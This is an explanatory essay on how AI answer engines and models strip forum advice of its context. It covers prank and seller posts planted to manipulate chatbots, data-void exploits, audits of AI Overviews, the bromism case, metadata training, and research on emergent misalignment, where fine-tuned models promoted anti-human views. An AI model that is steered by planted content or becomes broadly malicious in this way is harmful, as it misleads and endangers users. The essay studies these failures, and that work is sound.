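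Some AI systems do look for the surrounding conversation. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) describes one that drafts fact-checking notes for posts on the social network X, and prints its instructions. The model must look for signs that the account is a parody, then fetch the thread and the top comments to work out how other people took the post, before it searches for evidence. On the pizza thread, this procedure might well have found a reply that treated the post as a joke.

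### Pranks and planted posts

Comments are less helpful when everyone is in on a joke. In 2023, a Reddit user noticed that The Portal, a gaming blog, seemed to be using AI to turn forum discussions into articles. Engadget's *Redditors troll an AI content farm into covering a fake 'WoW' feature* describes how the user tried to trick the site with a post about "Glorbo", an invented World of Warcraft feature. The post expressed a wish that "some major bot operated news websites" would publish an article about it, and Kotaku counted 2,000 upvotes. The Portal reported the feature as fact and later deleted the article, according to TheWrap's *Reddit Baits AI-Driven Website Into Posting Fake News*.

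The Portal was a content site, not an answer engine, and looking for Glorbo is harmless. The case is still a clean test because the false article came directly from a forum post whose second sentence explained the trick. Members voted for the post because it was a good prank, so a program that used votes as a sign of accuracy would have wrongly rated it as accurate.

In autumn 2024, Londoners on Reddit tried something similar. They praised Angus Steakhouse, a chain The Independent calls "bang-average", to keep tourists out of the restaurants they liked. At least five more threads appeared within days. One commenter, quoted by Gizmodo, hoped AI would learn from the "ringing endorsement" and send the tourists there. The moderators joined in, answering complaints about spam by saying that the chain was obviously the best steakhouse in London.

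The evidence that AI fell for the steakhouse prank is weaker than the evidence for the glue comment, although people often cite it as an example. One writer who searched for the best steak sandwich in London at the time found the joke threads among the ordinary links but saw no AI Overview. The prank would also be harder to detect than the glue comment. Recommending a steakhouse is normal, so the wording gives little sign of a joke, and a system that checked the replies would find plenty of people agreeing. To recognise the joke, a reader needs to know what Londoners think of the chain, as the community's members did but strangers did not.

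Sellers have a stronger motive than pranksters to plant posts for chatbots to repeat. In 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, accused companies of secretly posting there for this purpose. The companies sold hormone replacement therapy and peptides, short chains of amino acids that some sellers market for unapproved uses or on the grey market. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that the moderators banned new posts on both subjects. The moderators' account doesn't trace any particular chatbot answer to a planted post.

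If the moderators are right, these posts mislead forum members too, so the problem exists before a chatbot repeats them. But regulars can check whether an account has ever posted about anything else and ask the poster awkward questions, while someone who reads the same claim in a chatbot's answer has no account to check.

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) suggests how often planted text can reach an answer when little else exists on a topic. The researchers found 56 such topics, published one web page about each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. The page turned up in 31% of the answers, which nearly always used its content and linked to it. Only 26.8% of the content that the systems used or cited came with a warning. Sceptical questions did slightly better than neutral or excited ones, but neither tone nor the choice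 of system made a large difference.

The 31% applies to people who already ask about the planted topic by name. Guerra and colleagues assumed that something else, such as a post or a friend, had prompted the question. For an ordinary question about vitamins, the pages would face far more competition. They were also not forum posts, which have the advantage of appearing on an established site. A single fluent answer hides how little supports it. Guerra and colleagues point out that a traditional search would at least have listed an odd mixture of blogs and fringe forums, which might make a reader suspicious.

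### When the passages disagree

An answer engine finds several pages on most subjects, and some of them contradict each other. To test how a model handles such contradictions, Wan and colleagues collected web pages that gave opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one passage for each side and asked it to answer yes or no using only those passages. They repeated this with many pairs and measured how often the model's answer agreed with each passage.

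Passages won mainly because they were relevant to the question. Adding a line that merely said the text was about the question substantially improved a passage's chances. Scientific references and other features that people tend to look for had little effect or a slightly negative one. The five models in this test, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now several generations old. If newer models show the same pattern, the confident second post in the knife thread has an advantage over the thirtieth, even when the model receives both.

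*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how a statement's source affects whether language models favour it. The researchers gave 13 open models two conflicting statements about invented people, places and products, each credited to an invented source. Eleven of the models favoured both governments and newspapers over both private individuals and social media users. Repetition easily overturned this preference, and it had more influence than the number of people making the statement. When the social media user's statement appeared twice, all the models shifted towards it, although the second copy came from the same user and added no evidence. When the researchers instead credited a single copy to two users, the models largely continued to favour the government's statement.

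Forums contain a lot of repeated text because members quote the posts they answer. A thread in which three people attack a bad tip may contain the tip four times. Similarly, the glue advice appeared on many more pages after journalists made fun of it. Both cases differ somewhat from what Schuster and colleagues tested, because the copies in their tests carried no objections. Their models also had to pick an answer from a list without reasoning first, which commercial systems don't have to do. Asking the models to disregard repetition reduced its effect but usually didn't remove it. Training one small model further and adding a prompt about credibility reduced the effect by up to 79.2%.

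The two experiments are more consistent than they first appear, because they gave the models different information. Wan and colleagues included no web addresses or dates, so their models had little basis for preferring a hospital's page to a stranger's post. Schuster and colleagues supplied the names of sources, and the models used them. Some of the failure to weigh sources may therefore arise before the model reads the text, when the software splits up the page and discards its labels.

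### Lost conditions

An answer can also take its words from a trustworthy page and reverse their meaning. Google says its featured snippets, the forerunners of AI Overviews, show an extract from a web page above its link when "specific passages" can answer a question. In 2021, a snippet presented a page's list of things not to do to someone having a seizure as things to do, according to an August 2022 news article reproduced by TechYes. Nobody traced this error to a forum.

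The error probably occurred because a program copied a list without the "Do not" heading above it, which reversed the advice even though every copied word was accurate. This can happen without a language model rewriting anything. In the same article, Google's search executive Pandu Nayak admitted that two improvements the company was then announcing would not have prevented the error. Two years later, Reid defended AI Overviews by saying that they were about as accurate as featured snippets.

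In May 2024, when asked which presidents had attended the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Google's AI Overviews replied that Andrew Jackson, who died in 1845, had graduated in 2005. Morris explains that the university's page listed former students who shared names with presidents. The answer left out that condition, which applied to the whole list as a heading would. The absurd date makes this mistake easy to notice, but a wrong age limit on a medicine would look like any other age limit.

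More often, a summary keeps the claim but makes it broader. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most models' summaries made broader claims than the texts did, even when the instructions asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. That trend may not have continued, since even the newest models in the study, such as ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, have long had successors.

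These were scientific texts, whose authors take care to state how far their results apply, which forum members seldom do. The cactus reply limited its advice mainly through the word "mine", which a summary can easily drop. The rate could therefore be higher for forum posts than for papers, but it could also be lower, because a two-line post contains fewer conditions to lose. Peters and Chin-Yee's results don't show which is true.

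In medicine, a true statement can do harm if a summary leaves out a condition attached to it. The normal range for many blood tests depends on age and sex, so a single range may reassure someone whose result is abnormal for their group. ContentGrip's *Google removes AI Overviews on medical queries* reports that medical experts and health charities have warned about wrong AI answers at stressful moments, when people may skip professional care because of what they read. That concern applies to health answers from any source. A summary can drop the column headings from a hospital's table of test ranges as easily as it can separate a forum post from its thread.

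### How closely answers match their sources

The audit by Xu and colleagues gives a better idea of ordinary performance than single cases like these, which attract attention because they are extreme. Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, the researchers collected trending searches from Google's American site in 19 categories, entered them in a fresh browser, and saved any overview along with the pages it cited. This produced 7,583 overviews.

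On published credibility ratings of websites, which run from 0 to 1, the sites cited in the overviews averaged 0.732, and all the links on the first page of ordinary results averaged 0.611. But people don't give every link on a page equal attention. The first link averaged 0.777, compared with 0.740 for the overviews on the same searches, and the first three links also scored higher than the overviews. Someone who used to click on the top result therefore does not, on average, get more credible sources from an overview. The ratings also apply to whole sites rather than individual posts, so nearly everything on Facebook gets 0.407, whether the writer is a nurse or a prankster.

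Social media and similar sites supplied 14.2% of the overviews' citations, far below their 49.9% share of the ordinary links. Reddit accounted for 0.87%, or roughly 530 citations. Trending searches are a poor guide to how often people get forum advice, though, because just over half were about sport, and questions about a dripping tap or a wrinkled cactus never trend.

To check the overviews' accuracy, Xu and colleagues had a language model split each one into single claims and compare every claim with the full text of all the pages that the overview cited. The results for 98,020 claims were:

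| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |

The last three rows add up to 11.0%, or about one claim in nine. The median overview had support for 93% of its claims. Two people checked 100 of the verdicts and agreed with 98, so the method seems reliable, but some of the apparent errors are not real. For example, weather pages had often changed before the researchers could save them, which made correct forecasts look wrong.

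Health had the highest share of supported claims of any category, at 94.8%. This doesn't show that AI Overviews are safest where safety matters most, because the figure comes from only 74 overviews and measures agreement with the cited pages, not the quality of the advice. The pizza answer repeated its source almost word for word, so it would have received the best verdict, "clear", if the researchers had been able to check it against the Reddit comment. An answer that told every owner of a wrinkled cactus to stop watering until March would also have been rated "clear" if the cited post said so.

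A second audit did try to judge whether the source suited the question and whether the answer kept the source's important conditions. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, to ten models with web search from five companies. They compared sentences in the answers with the pages linked to them, 761,495 pairs in all. In 30.6% of pairs, the answer misrepresented the page. In 27.1%, the page was the wrong type of source for the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question.

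Models that cited fewer unsuitable sources tended to misrepresent their sources more often. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources 8.0% of the time but misrepresented its sources 42.3% of the time. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. Xu and colleagues also found that better sources did not lead to more faithful summaries, so a company that removed every forum from its search would still have to make its summaries more faithful.

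Seo and colleagues report almost three times as many unsupported statements as the Google audit, but they studied different products and used a stricter test. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page that an overview cited. Seo and colleagues required it from the page linked to that particular sentence, so they counted a statement as unsupported if its link was wrong, even when another cited page supported it.

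Their scoring also had a level between full support and invention, for sentences that lost a critical qualifier or otherwise distorted the page. Few citations received that score. This seems to contradict Peters and Chin-Yee, who found that overgeneral summaries were widespread. The difference may be partly because Seo and colleagues judged one sentence at a time. The knife thread fully supports "Ten strokes a side at fifteen degrees", and an assessor who compares that sentence with the page can easily approve it without noticing the thirtieth post.

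Both audits are missing many forum pages, and neither gives an error rate for answers that draw on forum threads. Xu and colleagues excluded Reddit, Facebook and similar sites from the comparison because they could not reliably download their pages. Of the claims they marked as contradicted or unmentioned, 59.9% came from overviews that cited at least one of these sites. If the missing pages supported all of those claims, the 11.0% figure would fall to about 5.3%. Seo and colleagues downloaded 58.3% of the cited pages, and their failures were concentrated on forums and question-and-answer sites, which block automated visitors. They believe that including the missing pages would have made their results worse, whereas the pages missing from the Google audit could only have improved its results.

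## What models retain about a text's source after training

Both audits compared answers with the pages the systems cited. When a model answers from what it learned in training, there is no page to check, so the reader can't tell whether the advice came from a manufacturer's manual, a plumber or a joke.

Suppose the tap post is in a model's training data. Collections of web text often store each page's address, but developers usually train on the text alone, so the model gets no indication that a plumber was writing for other plumbers. The model learns to mention washers when people ask about dripping taps, just as people often remember a fact but not who told them.

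A model can retain some trace of a text's source, because forum slang differs from the prose of a manual. But it can learn several answers and still fail to pick the one that suits the reader. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) gives the example of asking when the school year starts. A language model will answer September, which is right in the United States and wrong in Australia. The model has probably learned the Australian date too, but nothing in the question indicates that the reader is in Australia.

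Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, measured how well models can name their sources from memory. They asked GPT-4.1 to answer questions and cite documents without searching. On questions about scientific papers, its answers scored 93 out of 100 for accuracy, but its citation precision was 0%. Citation precision was also 0% on questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, where the documents to cite were ordinary web pages. It reached 23% on questions about Wikipedia articles, probably because the title of a Wikipedia article is usually the name of its subject.

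The scores were zero partly because the test was hard. Many web pages have no proper title, so the researchers had a language model write one, and GPT-4.1 could not have learned a title that didn't exist when it was trained. A model may therefore retain more about its sources than these scores suggest, but not in a form that would let a reader look them up.

### A substitute for table salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no history of psychiatric or other illness, and said at first that he took no medicines or supplements. A blood test seemed to show too much chloride. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily and gave him an antipsychotic.

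He had bromism, or bromide poisoning. Bromide also makes the common blood test for chloride read too high. Bromism was well known in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide.

As he recovered, the man explained that he had read that table salt, which is sodium chloride, is bad for people, and was surprised to find advice only about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition at college, so he decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride. He said he had read on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning", the doctors wrote. After consulting it, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still stable, without medication, two weeks after he left.

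The swap makes sense in some kinds of cleaning. Certain hot tubs, for example, use sodium bromide instead of sodium chloride as the salt from which a device makes disinfectant. Members of a hot-tub forum could recommend sodium bromide to each other without warning against eating it. However, nobody has traced the answer the man received to a forum or any other source.

The doctors never saw his chat log either, so the remark about cleaning appears to be their guess. The answer may have included the purpose of the swap and the man may have missed it, or it may have left the purpose out. He described the conversation after an episode of psychosis, which is another reason to be careful with the details.

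The doctors concluded from the dates that the man had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, its response included bromide. The response noted that context matters, but it included no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The doctors concluded that AI can spread "decontextualized information", because a medical expert would be very unlikely to mention sodium bromide to a patient looking for a salt substitute.

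The doctors' question, as they report it, did not mention food, and an answer that includes bromide could be correct for a chemist. If the man asked the same question, the answer lacked a warning but was not false. The answer was much worse if he had said that he wanted to change his diet. Without the log of his conversation, nobody can tell which happened, so the case is consistent with advice becoming detached from its original context but can't prove it.

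In Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, OpenAI's spokesperson referred a reporter to the company's terms, under which users should not treat its output as a substitute for professional advice. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI tries to train its products to suggest seeking such advice.

### When a model is more cautious than the community

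In the bromide case, a substitution that suits a few settings was dangerous for someone who received it. A model can also fail in the opposite way, by giving everyone the same careful answer and leaving out the judgement a community has built up from experience.

In *Recognition Without Authorization*, Van Nuenen (2026) gave four models 11,565 posts from r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers about their partners, and compared each model's reply with the post's highest-voted substantial comment. One post came from someone whose partner monitored their location and restricted their friendships. The top comment began "This is textbook abuse. Leave." A model suggested an open conversation about how the behaviour made the person feel.

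To measure such differences, van Nuenen counted words and phrases about leaving, such as "break up" and "walk away", and about staying, such as "work through" and "forgive". The table shows the leaving words as a share of the two kinds combined. The right-hand column covers the posts with the most agreement, where at least 70% of the substantial comments used the language of leaving.

| | All 11,565 posts | 153 posts with most agreement |
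|---|---|---|
| Top-voted comments | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

On the 153 posts, the models' average was 0.46, about half the figure for people. Van Nuenen stresses that the gap was widest where the community was most certain. This is partly a result of the selection, because these are the posts whose human comments had the most leaving words. The models also used more of these words on the clear cases than elsewhere. Their average was about half the human figure across all posts too, so their caution was roughly uniform in proportion, whether or not the case was clear.

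On 891 posts, all four models independently put the problem into a category that involves harm. Their leaving share on these posts was still only 0.39, against 0.64 for the top comments, so the gap was not simply due to the models failing to detect the danger.

The models had apparently learned something about how members of the forum talk. When van Nuenen asked them to respond to a sample of 500 posts as a commenter there would, the gap between how often the models and the commenters advised leaving shrank by 38%. DeepSeek wrote "DUMP HER". Van Nuenen thinks safety training is the most plausible reason they don't write like this by default, but can't rule out that they reproduce an average of all the advice in their training data.

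The forum's advice isn't a standard of safety either. Members assume that the reader has their own money and somewhere to go, and think this too obvious to mention. "Leave" is therefore local advice, like the tap post. Members also hear only one side, can't check what the poster left out, and rarely learn what happened next. A suggestion to talk to a counsellor first could be safer for somebody with no income and nowhere to stay, but disastrous for somebody in immediate danger. The comparison includes no data on outcomes, and van Nuenen declines to say which advice is better.

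The results also call for caution because Van Nuenen used inexpensive models rather than the companies' best ones, and gave them only the body of each post, without the title or the name of the forum. Counting words is a crude measure too, since "Communicate that you want to leave" scores one point for each side. But two people compared 50 pairs of replies and judged the human one more in favour of leaving in 76% of cases, so the direction of the difference is probably real.

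### Telling a model which community it is dealing with

If models have learned how different communities talk, an answer engine might recover some lost context by naming the community in its instructions. In *Handle with CARE*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) tested whether naming the community helps models predict how it reacts. They used 2,166 news articles about COVID-19 shared in 207 Reddit communities in 2020, along with 9,947 of the most upvoted comments. Two Gemini models wrote a comment on each article, given either the article alone, the article and the community's name, or both of these with the community's description of itself and an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-5 then labelled the tone of the real and generated comments, and the researchers grouped these labels into positive, negative and neutral attitudes.

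Averaged over many articles, naming the community made the invented comments resemble the real ones more closely. A community that was generally gloomier than others, for example, tended to come out gloomier in the simulation too. But the name barely helped with any particular article:

| Share of comments with the right attitude | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Article only | 63% | 59% |
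| With the community's name | 62% | 63% |
| With name, description and reasoning | 60% | 62% |

Picking a tone at random would have scored 40%, and copying the tone of the most upvoted comment would have scored 68%, so the models were already fairly close to the practical limit without the community's name. Adding the name improved the match in tone for some communities and worsened it for others. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the match improved in 95 communities and got worse in 75. With the older model, it improved in 79 and got worse in 85.

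Sarcasm followed the same pattern. About 22% of the real comments were sarcastic. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote sarcastic comments 37% of the time when it had only the article, and 22% when it had the description and reasoned first. But the description and reasoning made it less likely to match the tone of real comments on the same article, which it did 31% of the time instead of 36%. Wen and colleagues suspect that the model had learned how much sarcasm to produce overall, but not which events would provoke it. Knowing how common jokes are on Reddit would not have helped a model recognize that the glue comment was one.

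The result covers reactions to news rather than advice, and both models come from one company. Still, it suggests that a model associates a community's name with something like a stereotype. Given the label "desert cactus forum", a model might predict relaxed attitudes to watering without being able to predict what the members would say about this particular wrinkled plant.

### Training with the source attached

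Another approach, called metadata conditioning, is to keep the source next to the text during training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that puts the website's name at the start of every document for the first 90% of training. The method omits the name for the last 10% so that the finished model also works without it.

In principle, this could limit how far local advice spreads. If the tap post always follows the name of a plumbers' forum, the model can learn to make short instructions more likely mainly after that name, rather than everywhere.

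The original purpose of adding web addresses to training text was to make training more efficient. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with full web addresses did as well on a set of tests after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary one did after 100 billion. Labels for a page's quality, topic or format made no noticeable difference to training speed. An address may carry more information than these labels, since a plumbers' forum and a tap manufacturer's site cover the same topic for very different readers.

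*MAPLE* tests something closer to the problem of advice. Mukherjee and colleagues trained some models from scratch on news articles with source labels at the top giving the web address, country and continent, and trained others identically but without the labels. They then asked 1,700 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census. They asked each question about two countries in turn and measured how often a model shifted towards the right answer for both. Among models with 3 billion weights, the one trained without source labels did this for 21.4% of the questions, and the one trained with them for 24.1%. The gain was smaller for models with 1 billion weights, from 6.0% to 7.8%.

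Most of the effect therefore came from stating the country along with the question, and the labels in training added a little. If nobody stated the country, neither model could switch answers, because it received the same question twice. Likewise, an answer engine that serves both plumbers and strangers needs some sign of who is asking, even if it has learned which advice belongs to plumbers.

The labels may also do harm when such signs are scarce. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages, in which the researchers control the hidden properties of every text. Models trained with labels became worse at working out these properties from a short passage, possibly because the labels had made that skill less necessary during training. A question typed into a search box is also a very short passage, but it isn't clear that the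 same thing happens with models trained on real forum posts, which offer many more clues than an artificial grammar.

The label's position also matters. *Beyond URLs* (2025) describes training runs with the label either before or after the document. A label at the start helps the model predict the text. When the label is at the end, the model has to predict it from the text, which is closer to remembering where the text came from.

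### Teaching a model to cite from memory

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to teach a small model to name the source of its answers without looking anything up. They wrote 100,000 documents of facts about invented people and gave each document a code. They trained the model on all the documents, used half of them to show it how to answer a question and add the code of the document the answer came from, and tested it on the other half.

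Putting a document's code only once, at the beginning or end, worked poorly. With the code at the end, the model learned to predict it from the whole document, but a question concerns only one fact. When the researchers repeated the code after every sentence, the model's top-ranked document was the right one for about 47% of the questions it had answered correctly. This made the training text about 80% longer. A single code also gave reasonable results if the model wrote out the rest of the document before citing it, but this lengthens every answer rather than the training text.

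A forum thread has a similar problem, because its name and title appear only once, at the top.

The invented biographies were extremely regular, with sentences such as "Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams." On more realistic documents, Huang and colleagues found that simply adding a title to the text achieved little. Their better method generated questions and answers that named the source, so that the model practised going from a source to its facts and from facts to their source. The table shows the precision of the citations by a model with 7 billion weights:

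| Type of question | No extra training on the documents | Title added to the text | Practice with sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" | 5.9% | 8.9% | 29.3% |
| Wikipedia | 20.0% | 24.1% | 30.9% |
| Scientific papers | 0.6% | 2.4% | 32.6% |
| Invented documents | 0.9% | 2.4% | 24.4% |

Practice helped, but about seven in ten citations were still wrong. It also required generating about seven times as much text as the original documents. That is manageable for a small collection but would be very expensive for everything a large model is trained on. To save money, Khalifa and colleagues suggest teaching models to cite only sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. Forum posts would probably be among the first to lose their source labels under that plan, although their readers need the labels most.

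A company could also look for the source after the model has answered. *DataDignity* (2026) sets up this task with 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and tests whether a method can tell a true source from a decoy that resembles it. The method must be given the documents it ranks, so a reader without access to the training data could not use it to trace advice about a tap.

Even a perfect citation would restore only part of the missing context. Readers would learn that the advice came from a plumbers' forum, and an alert reader might wonder what plumbers know that the advice leaves out, but they wouldn't learn from the citation that they need to close the stopcock first.

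### The same text can teach different lessons

Labels can also affect how readily a model absorbs a claim. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) trained a model on statements about which famous person a made-up name stood for. One random string of letters marked statements that agreed with the other training text, and a second string marked statements that contradicted it. The researchers then trained the model on new statements marked with the same two strings. When it answered questions, the model drew more on the new statements marked with the first string, although nobody had told it what the strings meant.

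The difference was small, and the model also learned some of the unreliable statements. But the result suggests that a model could learn to discount a forum full of spam if the forum's name stayed attached to its posts. This wouldn't help with the tap post, because "reliable" in this experiment means consistent with the rest of the data, and the claim that a worn washer makes a tap drip is consistent with any plumbing manual.

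A better-known experiment changed the stated purpose of a text instead of its source. In 2025, Betley and colleagues further trained finished models on examples in which an assistant writes insecure code. The models then misbehaved in areas unrelated to programming, for instance by promoting anti-human views. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. In a control, the code was the same but the user had asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, and training on these examples did not cause the broad misbehaviour.

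*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) offers the explanation that training changes a model most when the text is surprising. If a training example shows an assistant sabotaging a user's code for no reason, the model can make the example less surprising by becoming more malicious in general. If the user asked for flawed code to show to students, the request already explains the flaws, so the model needs to change less.

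Tan and colleagues turned this into a technique. They add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then remove it when the model is in use. In their simplest test, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. A model trained without the instruction learned to use both Spanish and capitals.

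The same method worked on the insecure code. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training almost eliminated the broad misbehaviour afterwards, though the model still wrote insecure code. An instruction that described the flaws in the code also worked, but a similar one that mentioned only writing code for users did not. The context therefore has to explain what is unusual about the text.

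Inoculation doesn't remove what the model has learned. Tan and colleagues found that other instructions, including some that did not call for the misbehaviour, could bring it back fairly easily. They studied only training on example answers, but they mention parallel work that found similar results for reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for good outputs.

Both of Betley and colleagues' runs used the same code, so the words around it must account for the difference. A model could therefore plausibly learn different things from a harm-reduction post depending on whether the text shows that its readers already use the drug or looks like advice to anybody. This is part of the case for keeping threads and forum names together in training.

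However, the experiments differ from ordinary training on forum text in ways that could change the result. The fine-tuning uses thousands of similar examples in a row, and in them the assistant itself behaves badly. In ordinary training, a forum post is someone else's writing in a collection of trillions of words, and developers train the model further afterwards. The insecure code was also harmful to the user who received it, whereas the tap post is good advice for its readers. Most importantly, the experiments measured whether a model became malicious in general, but a model that shows no sign of malice could still tell a stranger to take the headgear off without mentioning the water.

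Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model on the same forum posts, with the forum's name, the question and the replies attached for only one copy. They could then ask both copies questions a newcomer would ask and count the unsafe answers. None of the experiments described here did this. *MAPLE* comes closest because its models differed only in their source labels, but it used news articles, which are already written for a general audience.

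## What the system does not know about the reader, and what the reader does not see

However a model was trained, a stranger may send it only one line. Someone asking about a wrinkled cactus may not mention that it is a Christmas cactus, and someone asking about fasting may not mention that they have an eating disorder.

The answer is written in one steady voice with a few small links, so the reader can't see any disagreement among the people who supplied the advice.

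### The same answer for different readers

In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues measured how much an answer's safety depends on who receives it. They collected Reddit posts that asked for advice about health or money, and used a language model to turn them into general questions without the posters' personal circumstances. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions. People with professional experience in healthcare or finance wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as chronic illness, debt and isolation. Another AI model then rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a particular client.

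The answers averaged about 5 (safe) for a generic user but about 3 (somewhat unsafe) for highly vulnerable clients. For clients of medium vulnerability, scores were about a point lower than the generic rating on health questions but almost unchanged on financial ones. The answers scored 5 or 6 for the least vulnerable clients, so the generic rating was slightly too strict for them.

Nobody checked the AI judge against human experts, and it might rate any answer lower after reading about a client's illness and debts. Ratings dropped for all three models and both subjects, but the same judge rated them all, so the drop could still come from the judge.

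Real users often mention something about themselves. In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts from the client's profile to the question. This raised the ratings for highly vulnerable clients from about 3 to almost 4, still a point below the generic rating. The ratings did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals considered most relevant and those that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention. The two lists were nearly the same, and for health questions they shared an average of 4.5 of the top five kinds of fact. People therefore seem to know roughly which facts matter, though what they type when they are worried may differ from what they say they would type.

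The remaining gap could mean that five facts are too few, or that the models had the important facts but made little use of them. An earlier test, U-SafeBench, suggests that the second explanation is at least possible. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) paired 157 user profiles with 1,507 requests that would be harmless from most people. For example, a curious reader can safely learn how long a person can go without food, but the answer might encourage someone with anorexia. The model received the profile with the request and passed only if it refused.

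On average, 18 models refused 18.6% of these requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused the most, at 63.8%. These models are now very old, and the average also understates how often they refused questions. Roughly three quarters of the requests were instructions to an AI agent, mostly to buy something, such as alcohol for a pregnant user. The models refused only 9.9% of those, compared with 43.1% of the questions.

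Refusal is also a crude standard of safety. In one example, a person with depression wants to buy the ingredients for a margarita. A short remark about alcohol might serve that person better than a refusal, but the agent would fail the test if it then placed the order. Some other requests involve danger to third parties, as when a convicted arsonist asks how to light a fire quickly.

In and colleagues then split the task into two steps. The model first listed what it should avoid telling this user, then answered with the list in view. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 63.8% to 83.5%, without it becoming less helpful to users for whom the request was safe. The average across the 15 models they tested this way rose only from 21.3% to 28.0%, and four of them got worse. Most of these models needed more than the user's details and a reminder to think about them.

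### Noticing that something is missing

A system can at least recognise when it lacks an important fact. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 230 questions about the painkillers paracetamol and ibuprofen, 145 of them taken from Reddit. Two people checked each question against the product's label and decided whether the proposed dose was allowed (74 questions), forbidden (114) or impossible to judge (42). They agreed on 222 questions. Those they couldn't judge usually left out something such as the time of the last dose.

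The models answered 44.8% to 62.2% of the questions correctly, while always answering no would have scored 49.6%. They approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the forbidden doses. Models with similar accuracy could differ greatly in how dangerous their mistakes were. Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o mini both got slightly more than half the questions right, but Qwen2.5-14B approved 14.0% of the forbidden doses and GPT-4o mini approved 48.2%.

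Not all the errors came from missing information. One Reddit poster gave every number the model needed, but GPT-4o mini judged the daily total acceptable and overlooked that each single dose was too large.

The researchers also tried adding a checklist, which reminded the model to look at strength, timing, earlier doses and missing information, and a sheet of facts from the drug labels. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest of the eight:

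| What the model received | Questions answered correctly | Forbidden doses approved | Unanswerable questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |
| Question and checklist | 42.6% | 5.3% | 95.2% |
| Question and drug facts | 67.0% | 14.9% | 66.7% |
| All three | 62.2% | 12.3% | 76.2% |

The checklist made all eight models more cautious, sometimes too cautious. GPT-5.4 mini stopped approving forbidden doses, but its accuracy fell to 30.9% because it treated many answerable questions as unanswerable.

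The drug facts are more relevant to answer engines because they resemble what a search might retrieve. They made every model more accurate, but made six of the eight worse at detecting that the question was incomplete. If other reference texts have the same effect, retrieving an excellent leaflet could make an answer engine more likely to give a definite reply without any information about the reader. The study used only one fact sheet and two drugs, so it isn't clear how general the effect is.

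### How often models ask before they answer

Those models could say that a question was unanswerable, but they could not ask for the missing fact. When models are free to ask, they rarely do. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 real requests to a commercial AI assistant and found that over half lacked critical information. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked a question in fewer than 11% of these cases, and the bigger models were no better at it.

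These were general requests, and for many of them a clarifying question would have been a nuisance. Three suggestions at different prices are good enough for someone who wants a laptop but gives no budget, but a list of options isn't enough for a reader who asks which painkiller to take with a prescription they haven't named.

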